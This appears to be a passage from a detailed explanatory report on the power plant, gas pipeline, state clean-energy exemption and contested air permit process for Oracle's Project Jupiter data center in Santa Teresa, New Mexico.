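Fuel cells are clearly better for the climate than the simple-cycle turbines the developers first wanted, but much of that advantage comes from how inefficient those turbines are. Fuel cells are about as good for the climate as a modern combined-cycle plant, or slightly worse. However, a combined-cycle plant would emit more nitrogen oxides and usually need water for its steam system.

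### Is the permit figure a ceiling?

The 8.8 million tons is the most the plant should emit in a year, because it assumes that every cell runs constantly at full power, but it is not a legal limit. The July draft of the New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026) lists greenhouse gases "for reporting purposes only". It limits carbon dioxide indirectly, by capping the plant at 21,567,164 MWh of electricity and about 137 billion cubic feet of gas a year. Using that much gas would produce roughly 8.3 million tons, slightly less than even the department's lower figure.

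Methane leaks could add to the total. The draft permit requires at least 98 percent of the gas entering the plant to reach the cells. The 2 percent allowance matches the accuracy of the gas meters, so actual leaks may be far smaller. If the full 2 percent escaped, it would warm the climate over a century as much as roughly 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide. The plant's total also excludes gas that leaks from wells and pipelines before it reaches Santa Teresa.

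D'Ammassa reported that the older figure of 10.1 million tons was about twice what Albuquerque, the state's largest city, emits in a year, so the latest figure of 5.7 million would still be slightly more than the city's emissions. Wallack wrote that the plant would emit more than the entire grid of El Paso Electric or of PNM, New Mexico's largest electric utility, but that comparison also used the older figure of up to 10 million tons.

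Oracle has promised to match the campus's electricity use with carbon-free energy by 2031. *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) points out that the energy Oracle buys may not directly power the site. In that case, the fuel cells at Santa Teresa would emit just as much, though the purchases could reduce emissions elsewhere.

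### The October cap

The 5.7 million ton figure comes from Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, a press release dated October 15, 2026. Oracle and Yucca Growth Infrastructure proposed an enforceable limit on how many megawatts the fuel cells may produce at one time. Oracle said the change was a response to questions from the Environment Department and the public, and that the data center's planned IT capacity would stay the same.

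Oracle did not give the limit in megawatts, but it can be estimated from the emissions. At 0.41 tons per MWh, 5.7 million tons corresponds to about 13.9 million MWh a year, or a steady 1,590 MW. If cooling and losses add 20 to 50 percent to the computers' own use, that would leave between 1,060 and 1,325 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1,750 MW of IT power is probably too high, because the computers alone would then need more electricity than the cells could produce under the cap. Epoch may have counted hundreds of megawatts of spare cells as power for computers.

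The campus might instead get the missing electricity from El Paso Electric. Oracle proposed the cap and the grid connection in the same month, but it has not said how much power it would take from the grid. If grid power replaced output from the fuel cells, higher emissions from the utility's power plants would offset some of the 35 percent reduction at Santa Teresa. If the cells above the cap were always going to be spares, most of the reduction just corrects an inflated maximum, and the campus would emit about as much as it would have without the cap. Either way, an enforceable cap has some value because it would stop the operator from later running every cell at full power.

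### Backup and replacement

The fuel cells will also provide the campus's backup power. The draft permit prohibits every other kind of generator on the site, including temporary ones. The applicant told the department that the data center would need no backup other than the cells and what a grid connection could supply.

Each exhaust stack serves about 1 MW of fuel cells, so losing one group of cells would hardly affect the campus's supply. If the campus used large turbines instead, losing one could cut supply by a tenth. The gas supply is the weak point because an interruption would stop the main and spare cells together, whereas diesel generators can run on fuel stored on site. That makes a grid connection attractive for reliability, even if the campus rarely uses it.

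Fuel cells wear out and gradually need more gas to make the same electricity. The operator, which the draft permit names as Bloom itself, expects to replace the power modules about once every five years. Workers can swap a module while the rest of the plant keeps running. In a 2,462 MW plant, that averages about 490 MW of replacements a year. Over Oracle's 18-year lease, most of the modules would need replacing three times.

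### Can Bloom make enough cells?

Bloom could make 1 GW of fuel cells a year in spring 2026 and planned to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, according to Cleanview. If Bloom had no other customers, supplying Project Jupiter would take almost two and a half years at the lower rate, or about 15 months at the higher one. Replacement modules for the campus would later take up about a quarter of the output of a factory making 2 GW a year.

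Oracle has a head start over other buyers. In April 2026 it signed an agreement with Bloom for up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells across its American data centers. Only 1.2 GW of that was under firm contract at the time, less than half of what Project Jupiter alone would need at full size.

Other customers are placing very large orders too. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reported on December 1 that SpaceX wants 4 GW of Bloom cells for a computing center at its Starbase site. Bloom would need two years to make that many at the higher production rate. It can expand its factories further, and the delays at Santa Teresa give it time to build up stock, so a shortage of cells is less likely to hold up the first building than the last one.

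The size of the plant is also new for Bloom. The largest running plant on the Environment Department's list of comparable projects, at Red Lion in Delaware, has a capacity of 24.9 MW. Project Jupiter's would be about 99 times as large. The list also includes a 560 MW plant in Texas, which has permits but has not been built. The department accepts that the technology is "proven and commercially operational", but has reserved the right to reconsider whether it will work in a plant of this size.

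The plant would consist of many identical fuel cell units, so the emissions of one are a fair guide to those of thousands. Running them all together without a public grid is harder, because the operator has to deliver gas and air precisely to every unit and control the heat closely enough to keep the ceramic from cracking. If the developers later added turbines or engines to fill a gap in the power supply, they might need the stricter permit for a major source of emissions.

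### The disputes over other pollutants

The 92 percent cut applies only to nitrogen oxides. The plant would emit larger amounts of several other pollutants, as the draft permit shows:

| Pollutant | Draft permit, tons a year | After a 35 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 161.2 | About 105 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 124.0 | About 81 |
| Fine particles | 75.4 | About 49 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 37.2 | About 24 |
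| Hazardous air pollutants | 1.4 | About 0.9 |

The developers seem to have kept their 15 percent safety factor for all of these pollutants except the hazardous ones. The first four figures are each 15 percent higher than the maximum output multiplied by the emission rates in the draft permit's testing rules. The margin could reasonably cover differences between thousands of fuel cell servers, but it also means the plant could emit somewhat more than Bloom's equipment normally should without violating its permit.

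Volatile organic compounds are carbon-based vapors that react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone, the main harmful gas in smog. Elaine Cimino (2026), director of the advocacy group Common Ground Rising, argued in *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application* that the plant would add to air pollution in communities that already have too much of it. The concern is fair, because the site is about four miles west of the Sunland Park area, which does not meet the federal ozone standard.

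In its July statement, the state Environment Department estimated that the plant itself would raise ozone by 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter, less than a tenth of the level it treats as significant. Computer modeling for the developers showed that the plant would not exceed the standards for any other pollutant.

Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported on October 15 that agency staff had noted that newer modeling doubled some of the earlier estimates of pollutant concentrations. A doubled concentration can still be well within the legal limit, but an error of that size is a good reason to check the rest of the modeling. Oracle announced its cap the same day. If concentrations fall in proportion to emissions, a 35 percent cut would leave the doubled estimates about 30 percent above the original ones.

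Opponents have also raised the issue of toxic chemicals. The draft permit lists small amounts of benzene, methanol and xylenes, which are all classed as hazardous air pollutants. The total of 1.4 tons a year is low for such a large power plant. In June, Pitcock (2026), in *Setting the Record Straight on Fuel Cells and Toxic Chemicals*, asked whether fuel cells create toxic chemicals and replied that "the answer is no." That is too simple, and Oracle would have had a stronger case if it had given the total.

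Waste from the plant has received less attention. Cimino wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency had cited Bloom over its handling of waste from spent cells, and asked the state to require details of how much waste the plant would produce and where it would go. Besides worn-out power modules, the plant would produce waste from about 95 sulfur-removal units. Each unit would have two 1,370-cubic-foot tanks of absorbent material, which the operator would replace every two years. If the tanks are full, the plant would discard about 130,000 cubic feet of this material a year, or about one and a half Olympic swimming pools. The draft permit documents require the operator to follow any hazardous waste rules that apply to the material, but do not specify where it will go.

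The operator must test the exhaust once the plant is running. The first round must cover at least 1 percent of the groups of fuel cell servers that share a stack, and at least six groups while fewer than 600 are ready. After that, the operator must test 1 percent of the groups every year, starting with the least efficient. If the early results are good enough, it can test only two groups a year from each year's batch of new equipment.

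## Where will the gas come from, and why does state clean-energy law allow it?

The campus's gas would come through the Green Chile pipeline, an 18-mile branch that Transwestern, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer, wants to build from an existing pipeline in the El Paso area. Federal regulators were still reviewing it in October 2026, and New Mexico had twice refused to let it cross a short stretch of state land. State clean-energy law allows the campus to run on gas because a 2025 amendment excludes microgrid electricity from the state's renewable energy targets until 2035.

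### The pipeline

Transwestern applied to build the pipeline on January 29, 2026. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), it would be 17.77 miles long and 24 inches wide, cost about $60.2 million and deliver up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. A dekatherm is a million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. The fuel cells can't run without gas, but the pipeline would cost less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole campus.

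Transwestern would take the gas from the El Paso Natural Gas system and deliver it to a company called Green Chile Ventures. The system's southern lines draw heavily on the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region of West Texas and southeastern New Mexico, so most of the campus's fuel will probably come from there.

Energy Transfer plans a much larger pipeline in the same area, running more than 500 miles from Waha, Texas, to Phoenix. KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) cites federal filings showing that the pipeline would have a branch, the Red Chile Lateral, 50 feet from Green Chile. A second line could give the campus more gas, or a backup supply if the first failed.

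### How the fast track failed

Green Chile would lie entirely within one county, but it would be part of the interstate gas network, so Transwestern needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC normally reviews each major pipeline individually and decides whether to grant it a certificate under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act. Transwestern tried a quicker route, using its existing "blanket certificate", which lets a pipeline company carry out smaller projects after giving notice. If nobody had protested by April 13, the project would have been approved automatically the next day.

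FERC's own staff protested the application because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would leave historic sites unaffected. Transwestern did not file the finding by May 13, the deadline for resolving the protest, so the application became an ordinary section 7 case, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026).

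The Sierra Club, the Center for Biological Diversity and Food & Water Watch also objected, arguing that a blanket certificate is meant for minor projects and repairs, according to Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Orgs File Protest Against Green Chile Pipeline in Southern New Mexico* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the application incomplete because it did not mention that the State Land Office had refused a right-of-way on March 20.

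Public Citizen also suspected political pressure. It cited a White House energy adviser who had said in March that no federal agency would stand in the way of energy projects, and asked FERC to publish its communications with the White House's National Energy Dominance Council. FERC's staff slowed the project in this case, though the suspicion was understandable. Stan reported that Oracle urged FERC in May to move faster, writing that "time is of the essence".

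### The dispute over the environmental review

FERC's staff planned to publish an environmental assessment on September 4 and then take comments for 30 days. An agency can use this fairly short study only if it does not expect a project to have significant environmental effects. Otherwise, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which could easily add a year.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told FERC on October 5 that its assessment of the pipeline was inadequate because it left out the effects of the data center campus. He compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring "the emissions coming out of the tailpipe" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Torrez argued that the pipeline's only purpose is to supply Project Jupiter, and that the campus as planned cannot run without it.

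Torrez has good facts to support his case, but the law makes it difficult to win. Transwestern's application names a single customer, and the fuel cells would emit millions of tons of carbon dioxide a year. FERC does not regulate data centers, however, and in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving a railroad did not have to study the oil drilling and refining at either end of it. Torrez would have to convince a court that a pipeline is more closely connected to its only customer than the railroad was to the drilling and refining.

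### Less than a mile of state land

Most of the Green Chile pipeline's route is on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of that land after a 14-day emergency review, according to Grant County Beat's *BLM issues rights of way for Green Chile natural gas pipeline*.

The state controls a much shorter stretch, which New Project Media's *New Mexico denies state land access for gas pipeline* puts at 0.63 miles and Public Citizen put at roughly a mile. It is state trust land, which New Mexico uses to earn money for schools and other public institutions. The State Land Office said in March that the pipeline was not in the trust's best interest.

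Land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard rejected a second request on July 15, citing the small amount of revenue and the environmental harm, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). Stan quotes her calling the burden on the state's water and other resources "extreme" and approval "literally doubling down on dangerous emissions". Those are objections to the whole campus, since a buried pipe less than a mile long would use little water itself.

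Garcia Richard was the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor at the time, so the decision was also a political statement. Her term as land commissioner ends at the end of 2026, and Transwestern can repeat its request to her successor in January 2027.

Transwestern could also go around the state land or try to take a right-of-way through it. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company with a FERC certificate can use eminent domain on state-owned land if it pays compensation. New Mexico might argue that trust land is different because Congress gave it to the state on special terms. Still, the land commissioner can probably delay the pipeline but not stop it, and FERC's decision matters more. The Red Chile Lateral would probably not avoid the dispute, because a line 50 feet away would very likely cross the same state land.

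### When could gas arrive?

When Transwestern put off the start of service from August 2026 to February 2027, Oracle responded that the campus remained on schedule, KANW reported.

The February date now looks very optimistic. Green Chile was still on FERC's *Major Pipeline Projects Pending*, which includes applications filed as late as September 9, and Bowling described the pipeline as a proposal in October. It is unclear whether FERC has ruled since then. The December 3 deadline in its notice was for other agencies' decisions, not its own. Even with a certificate, Transwestern would need to acquire the last piece of land, and construction would then probably take several months.

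For now, a late pipeline has little effect on Oracle because the campus has no fuel cells to supply. The delay matters more for the power plant's permits. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* that the group New Energy Economy argued the state's air permit hearing was premature while the pipeline lacked approval.

### Can the pipeline carry enough gas?

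At full capacity, the pipeline would deliver 400 billion Btu of gas a day. A 2.45 GW power plant running for 24 hours makes 58.8 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, which leaves about 6,800 Btu of gas for each kWh. One kWh contains 3,412 Btu of energy, so the plant would have to turn about 50 percent of the gas's energy into electricity.

Bloom's cells can do this, but only by a small margin. The carbon dioxide rates in Bloom's data sheets imply an efficiency of 48 to 59 percent. The next table applies these and other efficiencies to the developers' successive plans. It converts the draft permit's limit, which is in cubic feet, at 1,037 Btu per cubic foot.

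| Plan | Steady output | Efficiency | Gas needed, dekatherms a day | Share of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbines | 2,210 MW | 36% | 503,000 | 126% |
| Fuel cells, top of Bloom's range | 2,450 MW | 59% | 341,000 | 85% |
| Fuel cells, bottom of Bloom's range | 2,450 MW | 48% | 419,000 | 105% |
| Fuel cells, gas limit in draft permit | 2,462 MW | 52% | 389,000 | 97% |
| Fuel cells, October cap | About 1,590 MW | 49% | 267,000 | 67% |

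Transwestern chose the pipeline's size in January, when the developers still planned to use turbines. At 36 percent efficiency, the pipeline's 400,000 dekatherms a day would have run only about 1,760 MW of turbines continuously, or 80 percent of the planned capacity. The developers probably meant to keep the rest as spares. Public Citizen wrote that the pipeline would feed "nearly 3,000 megawatts" of generation, but running that much at once would require 61 percent efficiency, which is above Bloom's range.

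The pipeline's size is therefore another clue to how much power the campus will use. The 1,760 MW estimate is only about a tenth higher than the 1,590 MW implied by Oracle's October cap on the fuel cells, and far below 2,450 MW. But that estimate depends on the turbines' efficiency, and a more efficient model could have produced nearly 2,000 MW from the same gas.

If the cap takes effect, about a third of the pipeline's capacity would go unused. The developers could later use it to expand the power plant, but they would need a new air permit.

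### What the Energy Transition Act requires

New Mexico's 2019 Energy Transition Act requires electric utilities to get 50 percent of their power from renewable sources by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. Their electricity must be carbon-free by 2045, according to The Electricity Forum's *New Mexico Governor to Sign 100% Clean Electricity Bill*. A power plant running only on natural gas would miss all these targets.

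The state calculates the renewable percentages from a utility's retail sales, meaning the electricity it sells to final customers. House Bill 93, which the governor signed on April 8, 2025, exempts microgrids. According to the New Mexico Legislature's fiscal report on the bill, electricity from a microgrid's own "self-source" generation does not count as retail sales until 2035. The exemption applies to the renewable standards for utilities and rural electric cooperatives, and to part of the Energy Transition Act. If none of the campus's electricity counts as retail sales, the 50 percent standard would not require any of it to be renewable.

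The exemption ends well before Oracle's 18-year lease does. If the campus opens in 2028, it will have about seven years without a renewable requirement. From 2035 its electricity could count as retail sales, five years before the renewable target rises to 80 percent. By 2045, all energy from such microgrids must come from net-zero carbon sources, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Fuel cells running on natural gas might still qualify if the state's definition of "net-zero" allows measures such as capturing the carbon dioxide or paying for reductions elsewhere.

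If the campus also buys electricity from El Paso Electric, those purchases should count as ordinary retail sales, and the utility would need more renewable energy to meet its targets.

### How the exemption got into the bill

House Bill 93 began as a bill about the public grid. The title of the New Mexico Legislature's *House Government, Elections and Indian Affairs Committee Substitute for House Bill 93* (2025) covers only technology that helps utilities get more out of their power lines, and how they can recover the cost. The title of the final version, in the Legislature's *New Mexico House Bill HB93 Latest Draft* (2025), ends with the added phrase "permitting the generation and distribution of self-sourced power".

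The Senate added the microgrid provisions on the floor, after the committees had finished with the bill. Cleanview describes this as a late-session amendment and reports that several lawmakers have called the exemption a "loophole". That word fairly describes the result, because a large gas plant avoids a law meant to move the state away from fossil fuels, but the legislature wrote the exemption into the law deliberately.

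The governor signed the bill only six weeks after she announced BorderPlex's campus, which raises the suspicion that the amendment was meant for Project Jupiter. But El Paso Electric still expected to power the campus when she announced it, and the exemption also covers other microgrids.

One practical argument for the exemption is that a campus that makes its own power avoids the long wait for a grid connection and the possible cost to other customers. Another is that Santa Teresa is beside Texas, which has no comparable requirement. If the developers had moved a few miles east, emissions would have been about the same and New Mexico would have lost the jobs and taxes. The bill's original provisions also had merit. *New Mexico Legislature delivers clean energy and climate wins*, from the Southwestern energy-efficiency group SWEEP, lists House Bill 93 as a success because of its grid technology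 plans and does not mention microgrids.

Oracle has promised to match all of the campus's energy use with carbon-free energy by 2031, a much stricter target than a requirement of 50 percent renewable energy by 2030. That promise weakens the argument that a renewable requirement would be impractical. If Oracle can meet its target voluntarily, the state could presumably have required half as much.

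State senator Jeff Steinborn introduced Senate Bill 39, the Microgrid Oversight Act, which would require microgrids larger than 20 MW to meet renewable energy standards. Project Jupiter's power plant would be more than 120 times that size. The legislature's 2026 session ended in February, and Cleanview's later account still described the bill as a proposal and microgrids' exemption as current law, so the bill evidently did not pass. Lawmakers can try again in the session that begins in January 2027.

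### The developers' renewable energy pledges

The developers have promised to build 500 MW of renewable energy by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032, according to Cleanview. The projects' average output would be well below that combined 1 GW, because solar farms in southern New Mexico average about 30 percent of their capacity over a year and good wind farms about 40 percent. The 2.45 GW campus would need power day and night.

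The table compares the pledges with the electricity the fuel cells would make in a year, which is about 21.5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) at full power or about 13.9 million MWh under the October cap.

| Renewable capacity | Yearly output | Share at full power | Share under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW of solar, 2028 | 1.3 million MWh | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 MW of solar, 2032 | 2.6 million MWh | 12% | 19% |
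| 1,000 MW of wind, 2032 | 3.5 million MWh | 16% | 25% |

Even the best of these results is only half the 50 percent that utilities must reach two years earlier. Reaching 50 percent with solar alone would take about 2,600 MW of solar under the cap, or 4,100 MW at full power.

Most of the new capacity would have to be built off-site, because a 500 MW solar farm needs roughly 3,000 acres, more than twice the largest figure for the site's area. The solar farm's electricity would go to the public grid unless the developers built a line from it to the campus.

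The 1,000 MW would also be far too little to meet Oracle's own 2031 promise. Matching all of the campus's electricity with solar would take about 5,300 MW even under the cap, so Oracle would have to buy most of its carbon-free energy from other companies' plants.

Cleanview calls the pledges commitments but does not cite a contract or permit that contains them. House Bill 93 requires no renewable energy from the campus before 2035, and the draft air permit covers only the fuel cell plant. The pledges are therefore probably voluntary, unless one of the developers' agreements with the county includes them. The county could still make them binding by adding them to the new community benefits agreement Oracle has offered.

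## What has held up the power plant's air permit?

The developers first applied for an air permit in November 2025, then replaced the turbines in their plans with fuel cells and had to apply again. Since July 2026, the main obstacle has been a dispute over when to hold a public hearing, which reached the New Mexico Supreme Court. The developers spent the summer asking for an earlier hearing, but in November they joined the state Environment Department in asking for a later one.

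### What the permit decides

New Mexico requires a permit to build any plant that could emit more than 25 tons a year of a pollutant that has an air quality standard. The fuel cell plant could emit well over that amount of carbon monoxide and fine particles, even after the 35 percent cut that Oracle proposed in October. Without the permit, the developers cannot lawfully build the power plant, but they can build the data centers it would run, because the permit covers only the plant.

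The department can refuse the permit on only a few grounds, most of them about air quality. It may refuse if the plant would break state or federal air pollution rules, or would push pollution in the surrounding air above legal limits. It may also refuse if the developers seem unable to finish the plant in a reasonable time, which became important in August. It has no authority over water use, jobs or the merits of AI. It also has little authority over carbon dioxide, because no legal limit applies to the gas's concentration in the air.

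Much of what people told the department therefore had little bearing on its decision. In its public notice, which Blackwood attached to a comment, the department asked people to explain how their concerns related to air quality rules. Blackwood's own objection was that New Mexico has no water to spare. Among supporters, National Hispanic Energy Council's *Public Comment in Support of Air Quality Permit Applications for Project Jupiter* (2026) mostly discussed jobs and training in a mainly Hispanic region, and Oracle (2026) opened its July 2 letter with jobs, public revenue and America's position in AI.

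Cimino, who did write about air pollution, asked the department to deny the permit or require a much broader environmental review before deciding. The department can demand better pollution modeling, but New Mexico has no general law requiring an environmental impact study for a private project.

The notice also calls the plant a "major source", a term that air pollution law defines differently for two permits. The developers designed the plant to stay below the 250-ton threshold for the construction permit, but its emissions of carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds would each exceed the 100-ton threshold for a separate operating permit. The operator applies for the operating permit after the plant starts up, so that permit can't delay construction.

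### The turbine applications

Acoma LLC, now called Yucca Growth Infrastructure, filed the November 2025 applications for the two turbine plants. The department at first found them incomplete. Under the state's Air Quality Control Act, it has 90 days to decide on this kind of permit once it has a complete application. Its first deadline was April 22, 2026, so it probably accepted the applications as complete around January 22.

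In December 2025, the New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that redactions hid large portions of the applications from the public, according to Buffalo's Fire, a Native American news site. The center asked the department to double the usual 30-day comment period and publish notices in English and Spanish. It also asked that any hearing be held in Santa Teresa, at least 90 days after the department released its analysis. The 90-day wait would have been very hard to accommodate, because the department normally has at most 180 days for the whole review, including any extension.

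The applications drew 7,155 comments, and two state lawmakers from southern New Mexico asked for a hearing. Environment Secretary James Kenney agreed on March 24, and the department postponed its decision to July 21 (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). Acoma welcomed the hearing and said it was confident the project would meet the requirements. Angelica Rubio, one of the lawmakers, wanted the people most affected to have "a real seat at the table".

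That hearing never took place, because Oracle announced the switch to fuel cells a month later.

### A hearing date that moved twice

The new application, No. 10883, restarted the review. In its notice, the department preliminarily determined that the plant would comply with the rules and said it intended to issue the permit by August 25. It based that determination on the developers' own analysis and had yet to complete a full review.

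In July, Kenney ordered a hearing on this application too. Source NM, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that the order followed strong public interest and complaints that supportive comments used residents' names without their consent. The department's deadline moved to November 23.

Both postponements, from April 22 to July 21 and from August 25 to November 23, were 90 days long. That is the longest extension the Air Quality Control Act allows for "good cause", which includes the need for a hearing. The department therefore appears to have used up its extension before the dispute over the hearing date began.

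An air permit hearing resembles a trial. The developers, the department and any opponents who have joined the case submit written evidence in advance, and their lawyers question each other's witnesses in front of a hearing officer. The officer reports to the department's leadership, which makes the final decision.

At a July 15 video conference to schedule the hearing, hearing officer Max Shepherd at first leaned toward mid-August. The first filings were due 30 days before the hearing, so lawyers would have had two days to complete them. Shepherd thought local residents had a right to a decision "as quickly as possible". Maslyn Locke, an attorney at the Environmental Law Center, replied that rushing such a technical case would create "significant due process issues", meaning that opponents would not get a fair chance to make their case. Shepherd settled on October 19 (Bowling, 2026, *NM Environment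 Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*).

Oracle accused opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging" and warned that an October hearing might leave the department too little time to decide. On July 27, the developers asked for an earlier date. Shepherd refused and promised to look into extending the November deadline instead. Two days later, Shepherd issued a written order moving the hearing to September 14. The hearing was now 35 days earlier, which left opponents less time to prepare and gave the department more time to decide.

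Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity questioned in an interview what could have changed Shepherd's mind between Monday and Wednesday (Bowling, 2026, *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled*). Cox asked Shepherd to restore the October date.

Oracle met with Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham on July 27, the same day as the scheduling conference. Mariel Nanasi, director of the Santa Fe clean-energy group New Energy Economy, told Searchlight New Mexico that the timing had led some people to suspect the state of putting the governor's economic plans ahead of a fair process. Kenney serves in the governor's cabinet, and secretaries of the department often appoint its hearing officers.

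Oracle's meeting with the governor is weak evidence of political pressure, because the new date could have innocent explanations. Shepherd later described it as an attempt at compromise, and September 14 is about halfway between mid-August and October 19. Shepherd had also already wanted a quick hearing two weeks before the meeting, and may have discovered after the July 27 conference that the deadline could not move again. But the opponents had good reason to complain about a ruling that changed within two days.

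### Should the state have waited for the pipeline?

On August 4, New Energy Economy asked Shepherd to throw out the application because the gas pipeline had no federal approval. The next day, Shepherd ordered the developers to explain whether they had another lawful source of gas and whether they could still complete the plant in a reasonable time. On August 9, Shepherd withdrew the order and left the questions for the September hearing.

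Cox had spent that weekend writing a brief for a deadline that no longer existed, and said he had never seen anything like it in an air permit case. Jennifer Bradfute, the attorney for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, thought Shepherd had corrected a legal mistake. She said a participant without a lawyer had pointed out several possible errors in the first order.

New Energy Economy's argument has some merit. Nanasi said that the developers' own application treats the pipeline as indispensable, and that it makes little sense to spend "months and millions" on a hearing about a plant that can't get fuel. The argument also fits one of the department's grounds for refusing a permit.

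Prokop reported in March that the pipeline, in turn, relied on state approval of the power plant. If each regulator waited for the other, neither could decide. Developers of large projects usually apply for several permits at once for this reason. The department can also cancel a permit if construction has not begun within two years, which gives New Mexico a remedy if the gas never arrives. By August the pipeline was late but still an active proposal.

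### The Supreme Court steps in

New Energy Economy asked the New Mexico Supreme Court in August for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes a public official carry out a legal duty. The group argued that the hearing was premature and that the schedule left opponents too little time to investigate the technical evidence. The Daily Lobo's *NM Supreme Court pauses key elements of Project Jupiter development* (2026) described the petition as a challenge to the hearing's constitutionality, since due process is a constitutional right.

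On the night of Sunday, August 23, all five justices agreed to stay the permit case, temporarily stopping all work on the case. Willis noted that the order did not address who was right. In a separate order, the court halted the use of a new well that supplied water for construction. Neither order stopped work on the buildings.

Shepherd withdrew from the case the next day. The Environmental Law Center and the Center for Biological Diversity had asked for Shepherd's disqualification the week before, arguing that Shepherd had failed to run an impartial proceeding. In an interview for *Contested New Mexico hearing officer for Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing* (Bowling, 2026), Locke called the effort to get due process "such a fight". The withdrawal meant that a new hearing officer would have to learn a record thousands of pages long. It does not prove bias, since a hearing officer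 may leave just to remove a source of delay.

Oracle said it had "complied with every required timeline", according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter permits*. Yucca Growth Infrastructure asked the court to let lawyers at least submit their written evidence during the stay, warning that the November 23 deadline could otherwise become "impossible to meet". Salas reported that the developers still hoped to keep the September 14 hearing date. The justices unanimously refused Yucca's request on September 1, without giving reasons.

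According to Bowling, Nanasi responded that developers should not be able to create an emergency and then use it to exclude the public.

### The attorney general's filing and the ruling

Two days later, Attorney General Raúl Torrez filed in support of both challenges. He criticized the sudden change of hearing date and said that the same rules must apply to a family defending a water right and a global corporation. The filing was unusual because an attorney general more often defends state agencies than sides with people suing them.

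Torrez's main legal argument was that the department can extend its own deadline for good cause, according to *New Mexico AG backs environmental groups challenging Project Jupiter* (Bowling, 2026). If so, the November deadline did not justify rushing the hearing. But the department seems to have already reached the 90-day limit on extensions, which weakens this argument. Torrez would have needed to show that the department could extend the deadline a second time, or that a fair hearing matters more than the deadline. The fair hearing argument is stronger because the constitution overrides a deadline in state law.

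On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay and denied New Energy Economy's petition. KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reported that the court also rejected the water challenge.

The ruling allowed the permit case to resume but did not approve the permit. Courts usually reserve mandamus for clear violations that people can't challenge in an ordinary appeal. Here, opponents could still challenge the department's eventual decision before the state's Environmental Improvement Board and then in the Court of Appeals, where they could raise the fairness of the schedule again.

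New Energy Economy lost the case, but the 25-day stay gave it more time, and the September 14 hearing date passed while the stay was in force.

### From October to December

When the case resumed, 67 days remained until the November 23 deadline. In that time, a new hearing officer had to take over, the parties had to file evidence and question witnesses, and the department had to reach a decision.

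The application was also changing. In mid-October, emails showed that newer modeling had doubled some of the estimated pollutant concentrations, and Oracle proposed a cap on the plant's output. Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) took the emails as a sign that the decision might slip past November. The state can enforce a cap only if it is in the permit, so the department would need to revise its draft and check the new figures.

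By the end of October, it was fairly obvious that the schedule could not work. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would officially rule on the schedule. The limit on extensions may explain their reluctance, since a second extension could have given the developers grounds to sue.

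The developers then helped solve that problem. On November 5, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that they had joined the state in asking for a later hearing. It was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the case down. Their agreement mattered because an applicant can probably waive the deadline, which exists largely to protect applicants from slow regulators.

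It is unclear how the hearing officer ruled on the request or what the department did on November 23. A permit by that date was very unlikely, because the request came only 18 days beforehand and the hearing still had to take place. A long postponement would push the case into 2027, after Lujan Grisham leaves office, so the next governor's environment secretary could decide it.

The proposed connection to El Paso Electric would give the campus some electricity even without the air permit, but the utility is too small to easily replace the fuel cell plant.

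### Did opponents have enough time?

The table lists the successive dates for a decision or hearing and what happened to each of them.

| Planned date in 2026 | What was due | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Decision on turbines | The department agreed to a hearing |
| July 21 | Decision on turbines | The developers switched to fuel cells |
| August 25 | Decision on fuel cells | The department ordered another hearing |
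| October 19 | Hearing | Shepherd moved it forward after the developers asked |
| September 14 | Hearing | The Supreme Court stayed the case |
| November 23 | Decision | The state and developers asked for a later hearing |

Opponents caused only part of this delay. The developers added four months by switching from turbines to fuel cells, which moved the department's deadline for a decision from July 21 to November 23. It would be unfair to criticize them for the change, because the new plant would emit far less nitrogen oxide, as many of the people commenting on the turbines had wanted.

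Opponents had been able to study the fuel cell application since spring, and this is the developers' best argument. Bradfute said that the application had been pending for months and could not have surprised the other lawyers. But the department did not release its draft permit and its explanation of the draft until July, and those were the documents opponents most needed to test. A September hearing would have given them about two months, in a case that Locke described as among the most complex and fastest-moving of its kind in her career.

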